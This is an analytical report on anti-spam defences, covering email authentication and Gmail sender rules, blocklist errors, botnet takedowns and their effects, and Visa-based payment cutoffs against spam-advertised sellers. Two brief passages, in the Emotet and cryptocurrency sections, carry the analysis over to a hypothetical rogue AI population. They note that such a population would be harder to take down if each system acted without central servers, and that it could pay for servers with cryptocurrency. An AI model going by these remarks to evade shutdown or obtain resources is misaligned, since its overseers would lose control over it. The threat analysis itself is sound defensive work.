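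Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC) connects these checks to the sender address the reader sees. A message passes DMARC if SPF or DKIM verifies a domain that belongs to the same organisation as the domain in the "From" line. The criminal's message above fails because SPF verified the criminal's domain, not the bank's. DMARC also lets the bank publish how it wants failing mail handled and request reports on who is using its name (Herr and Levine, *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)*, 2026). The bank can choose "none" (deliver as usual), "quarantine" (treat as suspicious, usually by filing it as spam) or "reject". The internet's main standards body moved DMARC to its formal standards track in May 2026 (*IETF Publishes Updated DMARC Specification*, 2026), after mail services had used it for more than a decade.

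A spammer can still register bank-alerts.example for about ten dollars, publish the right DNS records, and pass all three checks. The checks would be correct, since the message does come from bank-alerts.example. Authentication identifies the sending domain, but the receiver still has to decide whether to accept its mail. The receiver can now base that decision on the domain's history, because complaints count against the domain that sent the mail and a spammer can't exploit or damage a bank's reputation by forging its address. A new domain has no history, so mail services treat it with suspicion until it has sent wanted mail for a while.

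A domain can still earn money from spam after it is blocklisted. Blocklists also cover the domains that spam advertises, and Chachra (2014) examined the listing of about 40,000 such domains belonging to SpamIt, an affiliate programme (a business that runs the online shop and pays spammers a commission on sales). The lists caught 88% of the domains, most within 48 hours, and those domains earned only about $21 each before listing. The 12% that the lists missed earned about $1,900 each and brought in 62% of the revenue. These figures imply total revenue of nearly $15 million, roughly a third of which domains earned after they were listed. Chachra attributes these sales to some customers wanting the goods enough to find the emails even after filters had classified them as spam.

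### What Gmail requires of bulk senders

For years, senders had little reason to set up authentication, because receivers delivered their mail without it. Google had enough users to change that, and in 2022 Gmail began to require some form of authentication on all incoming mail. *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox* (Kumaran, 2023) reported that the number of unauthenticated messages Gmail users received fell by 75%, and announced stricter rules for bulk senders from February 2024.

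Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* defines a bulk sender as one that sends about 5,000 or more messages to personal Gmail accounts within 24 hours. A sender who reaches that number once is permanently classed as a bulk sender. Bulk senders must use both SPF and DKIM, publish a DMARC record, and use a "From" domain that matches the domain verified by at least one of the two checks. Marketing mail must include a one-click unsubscribe option. Senders should keep the share of messages that users report as spam below 0.1% and never let it reach 0.3%.

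For a sender of 5,000 messages, a 0.3% complaint rate is 15 complaints. If only 6% of Gmail's users ever report spam, as at Yahoo, that limit is less strict than it sounds, because the 15 complaints would come from about one in twenty of the roughly 300 recipients who report any.

A spammer can stay under the threshold by sending 4,000 messages a day from each of many domains, but has to pay for the domains. If a ten-dollar domain lasts one day, it adds $2,500 to the cost of a million messages. If it lasts a month, it adds about $83, which is still more than the few dozen dollars of profit per million assumed earlier. The rule therefore costs spammers most when mail services notice bad domains quickly.

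Google phased the rules in, at first returning temporary errors to senders who broke them and then, from April 2024, rejecting a growing share of their mail. In November 2025 it stepped up enforcement with both temporary and permanent rejections. Proofpoint, which sells email security, reports that Yahoo and Apple announced similar requirements and that Microsoft joined them in 2025.

Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter*, citing a Forbes report of Google's first-year figures, gives a 65% reduction in unauthenticated messages sent to Gmail users and 265 billion fewer such messages in 2024. According to Dark Reading's *Time to Get Strict With DMARC*, the 265 billion covered only the year "so far", up to about the start of autumn. That is a reduction of roughly a billion messages a day, at a time when Gmail was blocking nearly 15 billion unwanted messages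 a day. If the 65% figure covers the same months, about 140 billion unauthenticated messages still arrived.

But these figures measure authentication, not spam. The count fell just as much when a shop or a spammer started signing its mail as when a spammer gave up. A better sign is that Gmail users reported 35% fewer scams in the first month of the 2024 holiday season than a year earlier (Wen, 2024, *Email scams surge over the holiday*). Wen credits Gmail's new security features, including a language model that blocked 20% more spam. The sender rules also took effect that year, so we can't tell from this figure how much they contributed.

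Many senders did only what the rules required. Google accepts a DMARC preference of "none", under which forged mail still gets delivered unless something else stops it. Dark Reading reports that the number of domains with a valid DMARC record rose 60% in two months at the start of 2024. The share of those domains that chose "quarantine" or "reject" fell from 18% to less than 14% in a year. Companies hesitated because a small mistake in their settings could cause receivers to throw away their legitimate mail.

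### When the wrong sender gets blocked

A blocklist's mistake can stop all of a sender's mail to every receiver that uses the list, while a content filter's mistake usually affects one message. On shared servers, one customer's spam can get the mail of hundreds of others blocked. In the late 2000s the blocklist SORBS listed six of Google's mail servers, which carried a great deal of legitimate mail. Some list operators have also deliberately listed a provider's innocent customers to pressure a provider that would not remove a spammer.

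A blocklist can disrupt email even after it shuts down. ORDB, a list of servers that relayed mail for anyone, closed in December 2006, but many administrators never removed it from their settings. In March 2008, it began to return "listed" for every address to make administrators stop using it, and servers that still relied on it rejected all incoming mail.

Strict authentication policies have blocked honest senders too. In April 2014 Yahoo asked receivers to reject any message with a yahoo.com "From" line that failed DMARC. Mailing lists resend their members' messages from their own servers, which defeats SPF, and often add a footer, which defeats DKIM. Posts by Yahoo users bounced, and some lists automatically unsubscribed members whose servers had rejected the posts. Google's bulk-sender rules avoid this problem by exempting forwarded and mailing-list messages from the matching requirement.

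A wrongly refused message is in one respect easier to put right than one wrongly filed as junk, which may go unread. The sending server receives the refusal at once and normally returns an error to the writer, often with the name of the blocklist. The sender can then find the cause, fix it and ask to be removed from the list. Many listings of infected computers also expire automatically when the spam stops. Receivers can limit the damage from mistaken listings by exempting senders they know, or by treating a listing as one piece of evidence among several.

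Senders who disagree with a blocklist listing have little power to force a change. e360 Insight, an American email marketing company, sued Spamhaus and won $11.7 million in 2006, after Spamhaus stopped defending the case. After appeals and a new hearing, a court cut the award to three dollars in 2011. Google considers a bulk sender's request for help with Gmail delivery only if the sender meets every requirement. A sender whose complaint rate has gone above 0.3% must keep it below that level for seven days in a row before asking.

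## What did botnet takedowns and prosecutions achieve?

Filters and blocklists deal with spam that has already been sent, while takedowns try to disable the botnets that send it. The most successful takedowns cut the world's spam by a third or more within days, but other senders usually filled the gap within weeks or months.

### How a spam botnet gets its orders

*Spamcraft*, by Kreibich, Kanich and colleagues, describes the Storm botnet from the inside, because they ran some of its relays. Storm was one of the main spam networks of 2007 and had four layers. The lowest consisted of worker bots, the infected computers that sent the mail. Above them were proxy bots, infected computers that other machines could reach directly over the internet. These relayed the workers' requests to servers that the operator rented from hosting companies and used to run the whole network.

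Each worker requested a job and received a message template, lists of words and links to vary it with, and about 1,000 addresses. It sent each address a slightly different message, reported which deliveries had failed, and requested another job. The researchers saw more than 94,000 workers in under four weeks. Losing a few thousand of them would hardly have mattered to the operator, but none of them could send anything without instructions from Storm's servers. Storm stopped operating on 21 September 2008, when its rented servers went offline.

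### How to cut a botnet off

Most takedowns therefore go after the control servers. The simplest method is to persuade the companies that connect those servers to the internet to disconnect them. McColo, a Californian hosting company, had many criminal customers, and complaints about them achieved nothing. *How much did shutting down McColo help?* (Clayton, 2009) describes how McColo's two internet providers withdrew their service on 11 November 2008 after seeing the results of a Washington Post investigation. Six major botnets lost their control servers. The infected computers could still receive commands, and when McColo regained a connection for a few hours through another provider, Spamhaus saw them start sending spam again.

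The security company FireEye used the same approach in July 2012 against the Grum botnet, which had servers in several countries. According to Krebs on Security (2012), a company that connected the Russian hosts to the internet cut off about 256 addresses. Grum's operators set up backup servers in Ukraine, but these soon went offline too.

A court can also order a seizure. In 2011 Microsoft persuaded a US federal judge to let it take the hard drives of the servers that controlled the Rustock botnet and reroute the servers' internet addresses. Krebs on Security (2011) reports that two US marshals, two forensics experts and a Microsoft lawyer arrived unannounced at a hosting company in Kansas City on 16 March. With a few hours' warning, the botnet's operators could have moved to other servers.

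Some later botnets were built to survive the loss of their servers. Santos explains in *Joint Effort with Microsoft to Disrupt Massive Criminal Botnet Necurs* how the Necurs botnet did this. If an infected computer could not reach the server addresses in the malware, it calculated 2,048 possible domain names from the date and a number stored in the malware. The set of names changed every four days, and the operator had to register only one to regain control. If that failed too, the infected computers could pass a new server's address among themselves.

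Defenders who knew the calculation method could also list the names in advance. Shadowserver's *Has the Sun Set on the Necurs Botnet* puts the total at 6.1 million names for the following 25 months. In March 2020 a US court order made five American registries block or hand over their share, and 22 national registries elsewhere helped voluntarily. Microsoft and its partners needed to register only about a thousand names a year themselves. They pointed these at a sinkhole, a server that answers infected computers but gives them no orders. A sinkhole also records the computers' addresses so that internet providers can tell the owners to remove the infection.

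Police went further with Emotet, a botnet that sent spam to spread malware. They took over its servers in January 2021 and removed the malware from the infected computers on 25 April, according to The Record's *Emotet botnet returns after law enforcement mass-uninstall operation* (2021).

### How far spam fell, and for how long

Security companies count the spam that reaches their own systems, so their percentages are more useful than their totals. Just before the Rustock takedown, Symantec estimated the world's spam at about 52 billion messages a day, according to Silicon UK, while Commtouch estimated it at about 150 billion.

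The table's figures for McColo come from Spamhaus and from Virus Bulletin's *Spam levels recover* (2009). The Rustock figures come from Symantec's *MessageLabs Intelligence identified that global spam volumes fell by 33.6%* (2011) and CircleID's *Spam Levels Still Lower a Year After Rustock* (2012). The Grum figures come from SecurityWeek's *Grum Botnet*, and the Emotet row draws on The Record and Spamhaus (2021).

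The last column comes from *Analyzing and Modeling Longitudinal Security Data*, in which Edwards, Hofmeyr and colleagues applied the same method to 12 takedowns. They used a spam trap, a domain whose addresses nobody had ever published or used, which received 127 billion messages over ten years. For each week, they calculated the number of sending addresses per internet customer. They then used a statistical model to estimate how much each takedown had changed that number after one week and after six.

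| Target | Method | Immediate fall in spam | Time to recovery | Sending addresses after one week, then six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McColo, November 2008 | Internet providers disconnected the host | About 60% | Four months | −17%, then +45% |
| Rustock, March 2011 | Court-ordered seizure of servers | 34% in two days | Still 37% lower a year later | −20%, then −14% |
| Grum, July 2012 | Hosts and providers cut off the servers | 15–20% | One to three weeks | −11%, then +49% |
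| Necurs, March 2020 | Court order over domains, sinkhole | No clear fall, since Necurs was mostly idle | Not applicable | Outside the period |
| Emotet, January 2021 | Police took over servers and removed malware | Emotet's own spam stopped; no global figure | Rivals filled the gap within the quarter; Emotet returned after ten months | Outside the period |

Estimates of how much spam fell after McColo's shutdown ranged from 5% to 90%. Spamhaus thinks the low figures came from places that counted spam only after blocklists had removed most of it. Clayton's data from a British internet provider support this. Before the shutdown, the provider rejected up to 900,000 messages on some days because they were addressed to people who did not exist. Afterwards it rejected about 50,000 a day. The spam caught by its blocklists also fell more sharply than spam as a whole. Much of the spam that disappeared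 would never have reached a reader, so the takedown reduced the load on mail servers more than it reduced the spam users saw. Grum's spam was easy to blocklist too, and analysts at the filtering company Cloudmark told SecurityWeek that most of it had probably never reached an inbox.

The sources also disagree about how quickly spam recovered from the McColo shutdown. Virus Bulletin's figure of four months comes from Google's count of messages, whereas Edwards and colleagues found more sending addresses after six weeks than before the shutdown. They got almost the same results when they counted messages instead, so the choice of unit doesn't explain the difference. As they note, their single spam trap may have attracted a few gangs that recovered unusually fast.

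Of the 12 takedowns that Edwards and colleagues examined, six reduced the number of sending addresses in the first week, and only three showed a reduction after six weeks. Those three targeted Rustock, Bredolab (which Dutch police shut down in October 2010) and Waledac, where the fall was 3.5%. Police or marshals physically seized servers in the Rustock and Bredolab cases, which might be why the effect lasted, but two cases are too few to establish that.

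Botnets also sometimes stop without a takedown. Just before Christmas 2016, the world's spam fell by more than half and stayed down for at least two months. *Global spam drops by more than half* (Mackenzie, 2017) reports that the evidence pointed to the Necurs botnet having stopped, for reasons nobody knew. Emotet was inactive for more than five months in 2020, according to Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks. A fall in spam after a takedown could therefore sometimes be a coincidence, though the drop of a third within two days of the Rustock seizure is very unlikely to be one.

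Necurs had been mostly idle for a year when Microsoft acted against it. Santos saw no active control servers after March 2019, although Vumetric's *As Necurs Botnet Falls from Grace, Emotet Rises* (2020) cites IBM researchers who saw the botnet send millions of messages within hours in January 2020. The takedown's main benefit, which spam counts can't measure, was making it harder for anyone to reactivate an estimated 2 million infected computers.

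### Why spam came back

Taking down a botnet didn't always reduce spam. Microsoft's *Researchers knock out the Grum botnet* explains that Grum's infected computers had no way to find a new controller once the old ones were gone. Before the takedown, about 120,000 Grum addresses sent spam each day. A month later there were 150 to 500, according to Spamhaus' *Spam botnets* (2012), which declared Grum dead. But a rival botnet called Festi had already replaced its spam. Festi began growing a few weeks before Grum went down, so the takedown didn't cause its growth, but Grum's customers could switch to it. Spammers tended to rent from several botnets at once, and Gunter Ollmann of the security company Damballa told SecurityWeek that they could make up for the loss of one within a day or two.

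Shutting down McColo had a larger effect because so many botnets depended on it. It hosted the controllers behind more than 75% of the world's spam, according to Virus Bulletin. In 2009 six botnets still sent over 90% of botnet spam. By 2012, analysts told SecurityWeek, spammers had turned to smaller networks and kept separate ones for different kinds of spam, so that no single takedown could put them out of business. Ollmann thought the Grum takedown had done harm because it showed other operators which mistakes had let researchers track the botnet.

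Dispersing control servers looks more like resistance than the tricks spammers used against content filters. Retraining the filters could undo those tricks, but a more dispersed set of servers stays hard to take down. *Marked for Disruption* (Ife, Shen and colleagues, 2021) followed three malware-spreading botnets, Dridex, Dorkbot and Upatre, for a year after police and security companies tried to disable them in late 2015. The operators moved their activity elsewhere or carried on despite the takedown attempts.

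Operators who stay free can also rebuild from nothing. Emotet had lost both its servers and its infected computers by the end of April 2021. In November its operators revived it through another botnet, TrickBot, which installed Emotet on computers it already controlled. In Crawley and Tanaka's model, a rogue AI population that falls below its threshold dies out. Emotet fell to zero but recovered because its operators were outside the network and could start again. A rogue AI population with no human backers might not recover from such a loss, but the loss would be harder to inflict if each system could act without orders from a central server.

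Infected computers remain a resource for other criminals until somebody cleans them. Shadowserver's sinkhole records show that the number of infected addresses halved in about three months for Grum and about nine months for Cutwail, whose operators rebuilt it repeatedly. For Andromeda, a botnet that spread other malware, the daily peak rose from 1.4 million addresses in December 2017 to 3.6 million in September 2019, nearly two years after its takedown. Rustock's count, by contrast, fell 56% in the three months to June 2011, from 1.6 million to 0.7 million, according to Microsoft (2011).

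Jurisdiction also mattered. McColo's and Rustock's servers were in the United States, within reach of American providers and courts. In the Necurs case, the court had power over only the five American registries, so the rest of the takedown depended on voluntary cooperation abroad.

### The CAN-SPAM Act and the arrests

The United States passed the CAN-SPAM Act in 2003, and it took effect in January 2004. The act allowed unsolicited commercial email but required senders to identify themselves truthfully, give a postal address and let recipients opt out. It also criminalized some practices, such as sending bulk advertising through other people's computers without permission. Established companies had good reason to comply, but botnet operators were already breaking the law by infecting computers, and many of them lived where American police could not arrest them.

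The act had no obvious effect on spam volumes. Spam's share of email, as measured by Brightmail, rose slightly in the month the act took effect, and Edwards and colleagues found that spam grew dramatically from 2005 until the takedowns of 2008. MX Logic reported a fall between 2004 and 2005, but its figures can't separate the act's effect from that of better filtering or other changes. Perhaps spam would have grown even faster without the act.

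Arresting an operator had a clearer effect on that operator's botnet. Mega-D led the recovery after the McColo shutdown, and eWeek's *Mega-D Botnet on the Comeback* reports that within weeks it sent up to 48% of the spam in one company's traps. The FBI arrested its alleged operator, Oleg Nikolaenko, in late 2010, and eWeek's *Botnet Takedowns* describes the botnet as "presumed long dead". The Kelihos botnet returned in new versions after takedowns in 2011 and 2012. It was still sending spam in April 2017, when Spanish police arrested its operator, Peter Levashov, and the FBI redirected its traffic.

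Arrests do not reliably reduce total spam. Edwards and colleagues found 17% fewer addresses sending spam six weeks after the Bredolab operation, which combined an arrest with a seizure. But they found 21% more in the first week after Russian police arrested a suspect in the Hermes-Carberp case in June 2012, and 9% more after six weeks.

### Did repeated takedowns wear spammers down?

The takedowns may have achieved little beyond brief relief, or each one may have made operators spend money on new servers, new infections and better concealment, until much bulk spam was no longer profitable. Mary Landesman of Cloudmark and Eric Park of Symantec both told SecurityWeek that higher costs could deter future operators, even though Grum's removal had barely affected spam volume.

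Park's monthly totals seem at first to support the second reading. Worldwide spam fell from 5.8 trillion messages in the month before the McColo takedown to 2.5 trillion in the month after. The same comparison shows a fall from 3.8 to 2.4 trillion for Bredolab and from 1.6 to 1.2 trillion for Rustock. These three falls add up to 5.1 trillion, more than the overall decline of 4.6 trillion from before McColo to after Rustock.

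But adding up the drops assumes that each one lasted. If Symantec's volumes recovered by March 2009, as Google's did, spam later fell from about 5.8 trillion to 3.8 trillion before the Bredolab takedown, and the McColo shutdown didn't cause the lower level. Spam fell by another third between Bredolab and Rustock, with no major takedown in between. The affiliate programme SpamIt closed in autumn 2010, around the time of the Bredolab operation, so that drop is also hard to attribute.

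Edwards and colleagues conclude that other measures were probably the main cause of the long decline. Their model places the turning points in December 2010 and June 2012, which they tentatively connect with better real-time filtering and restrictions on card payments. This is good evidence that individual takedowns did not have large, lasting effects. It is weaker evidence against takedowns slowly raising operators' costs, because the model counts only changes in the first six weeks as effects of a takedown.

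Spam never stopped being profitable altogether. *Evaluating the Impact of AbuseHUB on Botnet Mitigation* (2016) cites Symantec figures showing a fall from a peak of 6 trillion messages a month to just under 1 trillion by 2012, and reports from other companies showing that volume stayed roughly level afterwards. It also describes spam as having become less important to the botnet business. Yet in 2016 the Necurs botnet was emailing so much malware that the world's spam could fall by half when it stopped sending.

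More recent operations have mostly had other targets. In May 2025, police in Europe and North America took about 300 servers offline in Operation Endgame, a campaign against malware that gets ransomware gangs into company networks. Criminals spread some of that malware by email, but they made their money from access to the networks, not from advertising.

*Assessing the Aftermath* (2025) examines two waves of seizures against services that flood websites with traffic for a fee. The first wave significantly reduced the kind of attack these services commonly use, but the second had no significant effect. If repeated takedowns wore such businesses down, the second wave should have worked at least as well as the first. But two waves are weak evidence, and spammers may respond differently.

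A consistent series of botnet rental prices from 2008 to 2012 could show what caused the decline in spam better than spam volumes can. If takedowns caused it by raising costs, the price of renting a botnet should have risen as spam fell. If filters and payment controls caused it by cutting spammers' income, spammers would have been willing to pay less, and rental prices should have fallen along with spam.

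The kind of spam that declined also fits the payment explanation better than the takedown explanation. Taking down a botnet interrupts everything it was sending, whereas losing card payments hurts only spammers who sell goods. Edwards and colleagues cite a Symantec report of a significant drop in pharmaceutical spam in 2012, after Visa had tightened its rules for merchants.

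## How well did cutting off card payments work?

Sellers of spam-advertised goods who can't take cards lose buyers the spam has already persuaded. Visa, some trademark owners and a group of university researchers tested this between 2010 and 2012, and their records show much more than spam volumes do about what happened to the sellers.

### One sale from click to delivery

In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues traced where the money went by buying from the shops that spam advertised. In one example, the Grum botnet delivered an email headed "VIAGRA Official Site" on 27 October 2010. The email contained a picture of pills with prices, which linked to a domain registered nine days earlier through a Russian company. A server in China supplied the domain's numerical address, and a machine in Brazil supplied the web page. The shop called itself Pharmacy Express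 and belonged to Mailien, an affiliate programme based in Russia.

At checkout, the shop passed the customer to a separate payment site, hosted in Turkey, which took the delivery address and card details. The customer's bank then sent the money to Azerigazbank in Baku, Azerbaijan, which was the programme's acquiring bank (the bank that accepts card payments for a merchant). Ten days later the pills arrived in a padded envelope from a supplier in Chennai, India.

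The spammer's work ended when a recipient clicked the link. The affiliate programme handled the rest and typically paid the spammer 30% to 50% of each sale. Levchenko and colleagues call this sequence the spam value chain and divide it into advertising, "click support" (the domains and servers that turn a click into a shop page) and "realization" (payment and delivery). They looked for the stage where sellers had the fewest alternatives, since a defender can interrupt the chain at any point.

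### Three banks for 95% of the goods

Researchers collected nearly 969 million links from spam sent between August and October 2010, and their software visited the domains behind 98% of them. They compared the pages and matched 38% of the links to 45 affiliate programmes that sold pharmaceuticals, copies of luxury goods or pirated software. They then attempted 120 purchases from the main programmes. Banks authorised 76 of these, 56 payments went through, and 49 products arrived.

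The researchers had to buy something because only the card transaction shows which bank receives the money, and most prepaid cards don't let the cardholder see that information. In ;login:'s *Interview with Stefan Savage* (2011), Savage, a project leader, recalls that the one suitable card came from a local supermarket and became useless when new American rules led issuers to stop foreign transactions. University officials also asked why the group couldn't use a purchase order. A student eventually found a willing card issuer by cold-calling.

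The 76 authorised purchases went through 13 acquiring banks. Three of them, in Azerbaijan, Latvia and St Kitts and Nevis, handled the payments for over 95% of the spam-advertised goods in the study. Azerigazbank alone handled more than 60%.

These percentages measure how much spam advertised each programme, not how much the programme sold. They are based on the assumption that all of a programme's shops used the same bank, which was true of the test purchases with two exceptions. They cover only three kinds of goods, leaving out gambling and pornography.

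### Why a bank is harder to replace than a domain

Defenders need a choke point, meaning a resource that attackers depend on, that few suppliers provide, and that is slow or costly to replace. Domain registration was a poor target, even though a single Russian registrar, NauNet, had registered almost 40% of the spam-advertised domains. There were about 900 accredited registrars, and spammers had already shown that they could switch quickly. The table compares three candidates, using figures from Levchenko and colleagues and from a follow-up study, *Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012).

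| Resource | Largest suppliers' share | Price of a replacement | Time to replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain name | One registrar, almost 40% | Under a dollar when bought in bulk | Minutes |
| Web server | One hosting company, just over 10% | From about $30 a month, even from hosts that ignore complaints | Available on demand |
| Merchant account | Three banks, over 95% | Setup fees, plus any money the old bank keeps | At least five days, often weeks |

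A merchant's largest cost can be the money that its old bank keeps. Cardholders can dispute a purchase months later, and if the merchant has disappeared, the acquiring bank has to refund them. Banks therefore commonly hold back 10% of a high-risk merchant's revenue for 90 to 180 days. A merchant whose account is closed after a complaint is likely to lose this money, which McCoy and colleagues say was more than a million dollars in many cases.

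Levchenko and colleagues kept buying from the main programmes for four months after their study. Many programmes changed banks in that time, but only one of the banks was new to the researchers. Few of the world's thousands of banks would knowingly take this business.

### From a test purchase to a closed account

A card payment passes through a card network, such as Visa or Mastercard, which connects the customer's bank to the merchant's acquiring bank. Visa has a contract with the acquiring bank but no direct relationship with the merchant. It can fine the bank or, as a last resort, bar it from offering merchant accounts.

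Visa tightened its rules in June 2011. It classed online pharmacies as high-risk, named unlawful sales of prescription drugs and counterfeit goods as examples of forbidden transactions, and raised its fines. Banks that wanted to sign up new high-risk online merchants needed $100 million in equity capital. From December, intermediaries that arranged such accounts also had to register.

Krebs on Security (2012) and McCoy and colleagues describe how a complaint then worked:

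1. An investigator buys something from the shop, and the card record identifies the acquiring bank and the merchant account.
2. The owner of the trademark sends this evidence to Visa, either directly or through the International AntiCounterfeiting Coalition (IACC), a trade body.
3. Visa passes the complaint to the acquiring bank, with a warning about fines.
4. The bank investigates. It can contest the complaint, but otherwise it has to stop the sales or pay fines that increase each time.

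In all but a few cases, the merchant account went out of use within 30 days of the complaint. The banks passed their fines on to merchants. The manager of one pharmacy programme told a Russian-language forum that from November 2011 merchants were paying $25,000 for every domain that sold Viagra, Cialis or similar brands.

### What sellers did after losing an account

McCoy and colleagues followed 40 affiliate programmes, 25 selling pharmaceuticals and 15 selling software, for about two years. They attempted 676 orders, of which 429 succeeded, through 30 banks. They also obtained details of about 170 complaints by trademark owners against more than 25 of the programmes. Whenever a merchant account stopped appearing in their purchases, they checked how the programme processed their next order. The table gives the results, with the number of accounts in each group in brackets.

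| Next purchase | Pharmacies, no complaint (141) | Pharmacies, complaint (32) | Software, no complaint (44) | Software, complaint (16) | All, no complaint (185) | All, complaint (48) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 35% | 9% | 41% | 13% | 36% | 10% |
| Went through a different bank | 47% | 78% | 41% | 50% | 45% | 69% |
| No further purchase succeeded | 18% | 13% | 18% | 38% | 18% | 21% |

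Complaints clearly went together with a change of bank. If they had made no difference, chance would produce such a large fall in the share of accounts replaced at the same bank less than once in a thousand times. (This treats the accounts as independent, which is generous, since one programme often had several.)

The evidence that complaints stopped sellers from taking cards altogether is much weaker. For 21% of the accounts with complaints, no further purchase succeeded afterwards, compared with 18% of those without. Among pharmacies, the figure was lower with complaints, at 4 accounts out of 32. Among software sellers it was higher, at 6 out of 16 compared with 8 out of 44, but chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in that direction about one time in nine.

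The comparison has other problems. Every account in the table had stopped working, and some of those without complaints may have closed because a bank had become nervous about Visa's new rules. So the 18% doesn't show what would have happened without any pressure. Trademark owners also chose their targets, and if they went after the biggest programmes first, they may have picked the ones best able to find another bank. Finally, some orders failed only because the shop had recognised the researchers.

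It took two rounds of complaints to make PharmCash, a medium-sized pharmacy programme, change banks. It had one account in Mauritius and one in Georgia when the first complaints arrived in mid-November 2011. Both were out of use within two months, but PharmCash opened a new account at each bank. After the second round it lost those too, and moved to the Bank of China and the Agricultural Bank of China.

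Each move could interrupt sales, cost the programme its held-back revenue and drive away the spammers who worked as its affiliates. In the comments under the Krebs article, Savage wrote that the top 10% of a programme's affiliates brought in 75% to 85% of its revenue, and that affiliates left when a programme couldn't process payments reliably. He described two of the pharmacy programmes in the study as "basically shut down" by October 2012.

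### Why the campaign against software sellers did more

The best evidence about pirated software comes from the sellers. In November 2011 a large software company, which the researchers don't name, began filing complaints against all the programmes that sold pirated software. Late that month, a programme called OEMPay told its affiliates that "our bank has stopped working" and suspended its business. Someone on an underground forum soon reported that all such programmes had closed.

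That was an exaggeration. Half of the software accounts that received complaints were replaced by working accounts at other banks. Only a trademark's owner could complain about its misuse, so two programmes kept their banks by removing the complaining company's products. Bad luck also played a part, since one of the four banks that software sellers used was caught up in an unrelated Baltic banking crisis that month. Still, Krebs on Security quoted Savage as saying that the campaign "all but shut down" the trade.

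McCoy and colleagues attribute the company's success to persistence. It targeted each new account as soon as a seller obtained it, so a bank that accepted a software seller could expect trouble almost immediately. Even banks and intermediaries that specialised in high-risk merchants had no reason to want such a client. Pharmacies faced less comprehensive complaints and were a larger, more sophisticated and more profitable business.

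A rough calculation shows why closing accounts quickly matters so much. Savage put the net revenue of pharmacy programmes at 10% to 20% of sales. Suppose a bank holds back 10% of sales for 90 days, and a complaint closes the account after 60. The programme loses the entire holdback and keeps between nothing and 10% of its sales, before fines and setup fees. If the account lasts a year, the bank has already released most of the held-back money, and the programme can easily absorb the loss. Speed mattered for the same reason when providers closed spammers' webmail accounts.

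### How sellers protected their accounts

Sellers first responded by screening out test buyers. A trademark owner needed a successful test purchase to identify a shop's bank. Fourteen pharmacy programmes telephoned customers to confirm orders. Others refused cards from particular issuers, or stopped offering Visa to anyone who appeared to be in the United States. One programme, RxCashCow, began asking new customers for scans of their driving licence and payment card.

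This gave sellers the same problem that a spam filter has with false positives, because they lost a sale whenever they turned away a real customer. An affiliate of RxCashCow complained that only about 10% of orders were now going through. Some programmes accepted orders only from existing customers, although an earlier study had found that repeat orders could make up just 30% of sales.

Sellers kept screening orders for test buyers and got better at it. Krebs on Security (2013) reported that underground shops were investing in fraud-detection systems and hiring people to check suspicious orders by hand. By 2016, specialist payment companies had taken over much of this work for sellers of counterfeit goods. *Bullet-Proof Credit Card Processing* (McCoy, 2016) describes how these companies shared blacklists of suspected test buyers. They were also expert at setting up shell companies and opening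 merchant accounts, according to APWG's *New York University Scientists Trace Cybercrime Banking Networks*.

Sellers also responded by lying about what they sold. Every merchant account has a category code, and in 2010 close to 90% of pharmacy transactions carried the right one. After Visa singled out the pharmacy codes in its new rules, sellers began to disguise themselves as cosmetics shops or grocers. In the last two months of the study by McCoy and colleagues, nearly 70% of pharmacy transactions had the wrong code.

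Miscoding weakens a proposal that Levchenko and colleagues had made a year earlier. They suggested that American card issuers refuse certain categories of online payment to the few banks that served spammers, as some issuers already did with payments for online gambling. Issuers could update their list of banks faster than sellers could open new accounts. But if most pharmacies are miscoded as other kinds of shop, an issuer can block them only by also refusing payments to a suspect bank's cosmetics shops and grocers.

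Some sellers took card payments through the merchant account of an unrelated business. One software programme used the account of a car rental agency in Spain, and two pharmacy programmes used an online wallet company's account. These arrangements were fragile because they broke the card networks' rules whatever the goods were, and complaints didn't have to come from a trademark owner.

Pharmacies also began replacing brand-name drugs with generic versions, offering sildenafil citrate instead of Viagra. This removed the trademark owner's grounds for complaint, but many customers had never heard of sildenafil citrate. In 2012 it was still unclear whether the card networks would accept the change or treat the sales as patent violations.

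### Could sellers switch to cryptocurrency?

A few programmes that lost card processing tried PayPal, Western Union, bank transfers or cash on delivery. Some software sellers tried Bitcoin, but McCoy and colleagues report that "by all accounts this has not been successful". According to Savage, sales fell by an order of magnitude because most customers were Americans who wouldn't use unfamiliar ways to pay. The invented campaign that needs two buyers per million messages to cover its costs would now need about twenty people per million who wanted to buy, because only about one in ten would complete the payment.

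*On the Rise of Payment Firms* (Berg, 2022) used three million observations from a legitimate online retailer and found that about a quarter of customers gave up on a purchase when their preferred payment method was not readily available. The tenfold drop is much larger, presumably because Bitcoin was less familiar to most people in 2012 than a second mainstream payment method is to an ordinary shopper.

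Better evidence about Bitcoin comes from another criminal business, the "booter" services that flood websites with traffic for a fee. *Stress Testing the Booters* (Karami, Park and McCoy, 2016) examines how these services operated. Researchers posed as customers to identify the services' PayPal accounts, which PayPal then shut down. Krebs on Security (2015) reports that the share of booters still active fell from 70–80% to about 50% within a day or two, and eventually to around 10%. New PayPal accounts lasted an average of 3.5 days. More than half a dozen services switched to Bitcoin and lost many of their customers.

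The customer database of vDOS, one of the largest DDoS-for-hire services, later leaked. *Undermining Cybercrime* (Pandey, Brunt and McCoy, 2017) used it to show that customers who had paid through PayPal or similar services were unlikely to switch to Bitcoin. According to PYMNTS, vDOS's revenue fell from over $42,000 a month just before PayPal's intervention to just over $20,000 in its last full month. So losing PayPal roughly halved its income, but vDOS closed only after someone hacked it and police arrested its operators.

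The vDOS data end in 2016. Many more people have used cryptocurrency since, so a seller that lost card payments today would probably keep more of its customers. Savage also named two exceptions in 2012. Victims of ransomware (malware that locks a computer's files until the owner pays) are frightened enough to learn an unfamiliar payment system, and people who want drugs such as oxycodone are determined enough to do so. Cryptocurrency therefore helped extortion more than it helped sales of cheap pills to casual buyers. A rogue AI that needed to pay for servers would presumably be determined too.

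### Did the effect last?

Trademark owners kept closing accounts. The Los Angeles Times (2015) reported the IACC's claim that it had helped to shut down more than 4,900 merchant accounts, used by 200,000 counterfeit-goods websites, since 2012. But the IACC's records showed that the Bank of China and two other state-controlled Chinese banks had been processing payments for counterfeiters. The number of closed accounts measures enforcement effort rather than how many sellers gave up, and a seller who loses three accounts is counted three times.

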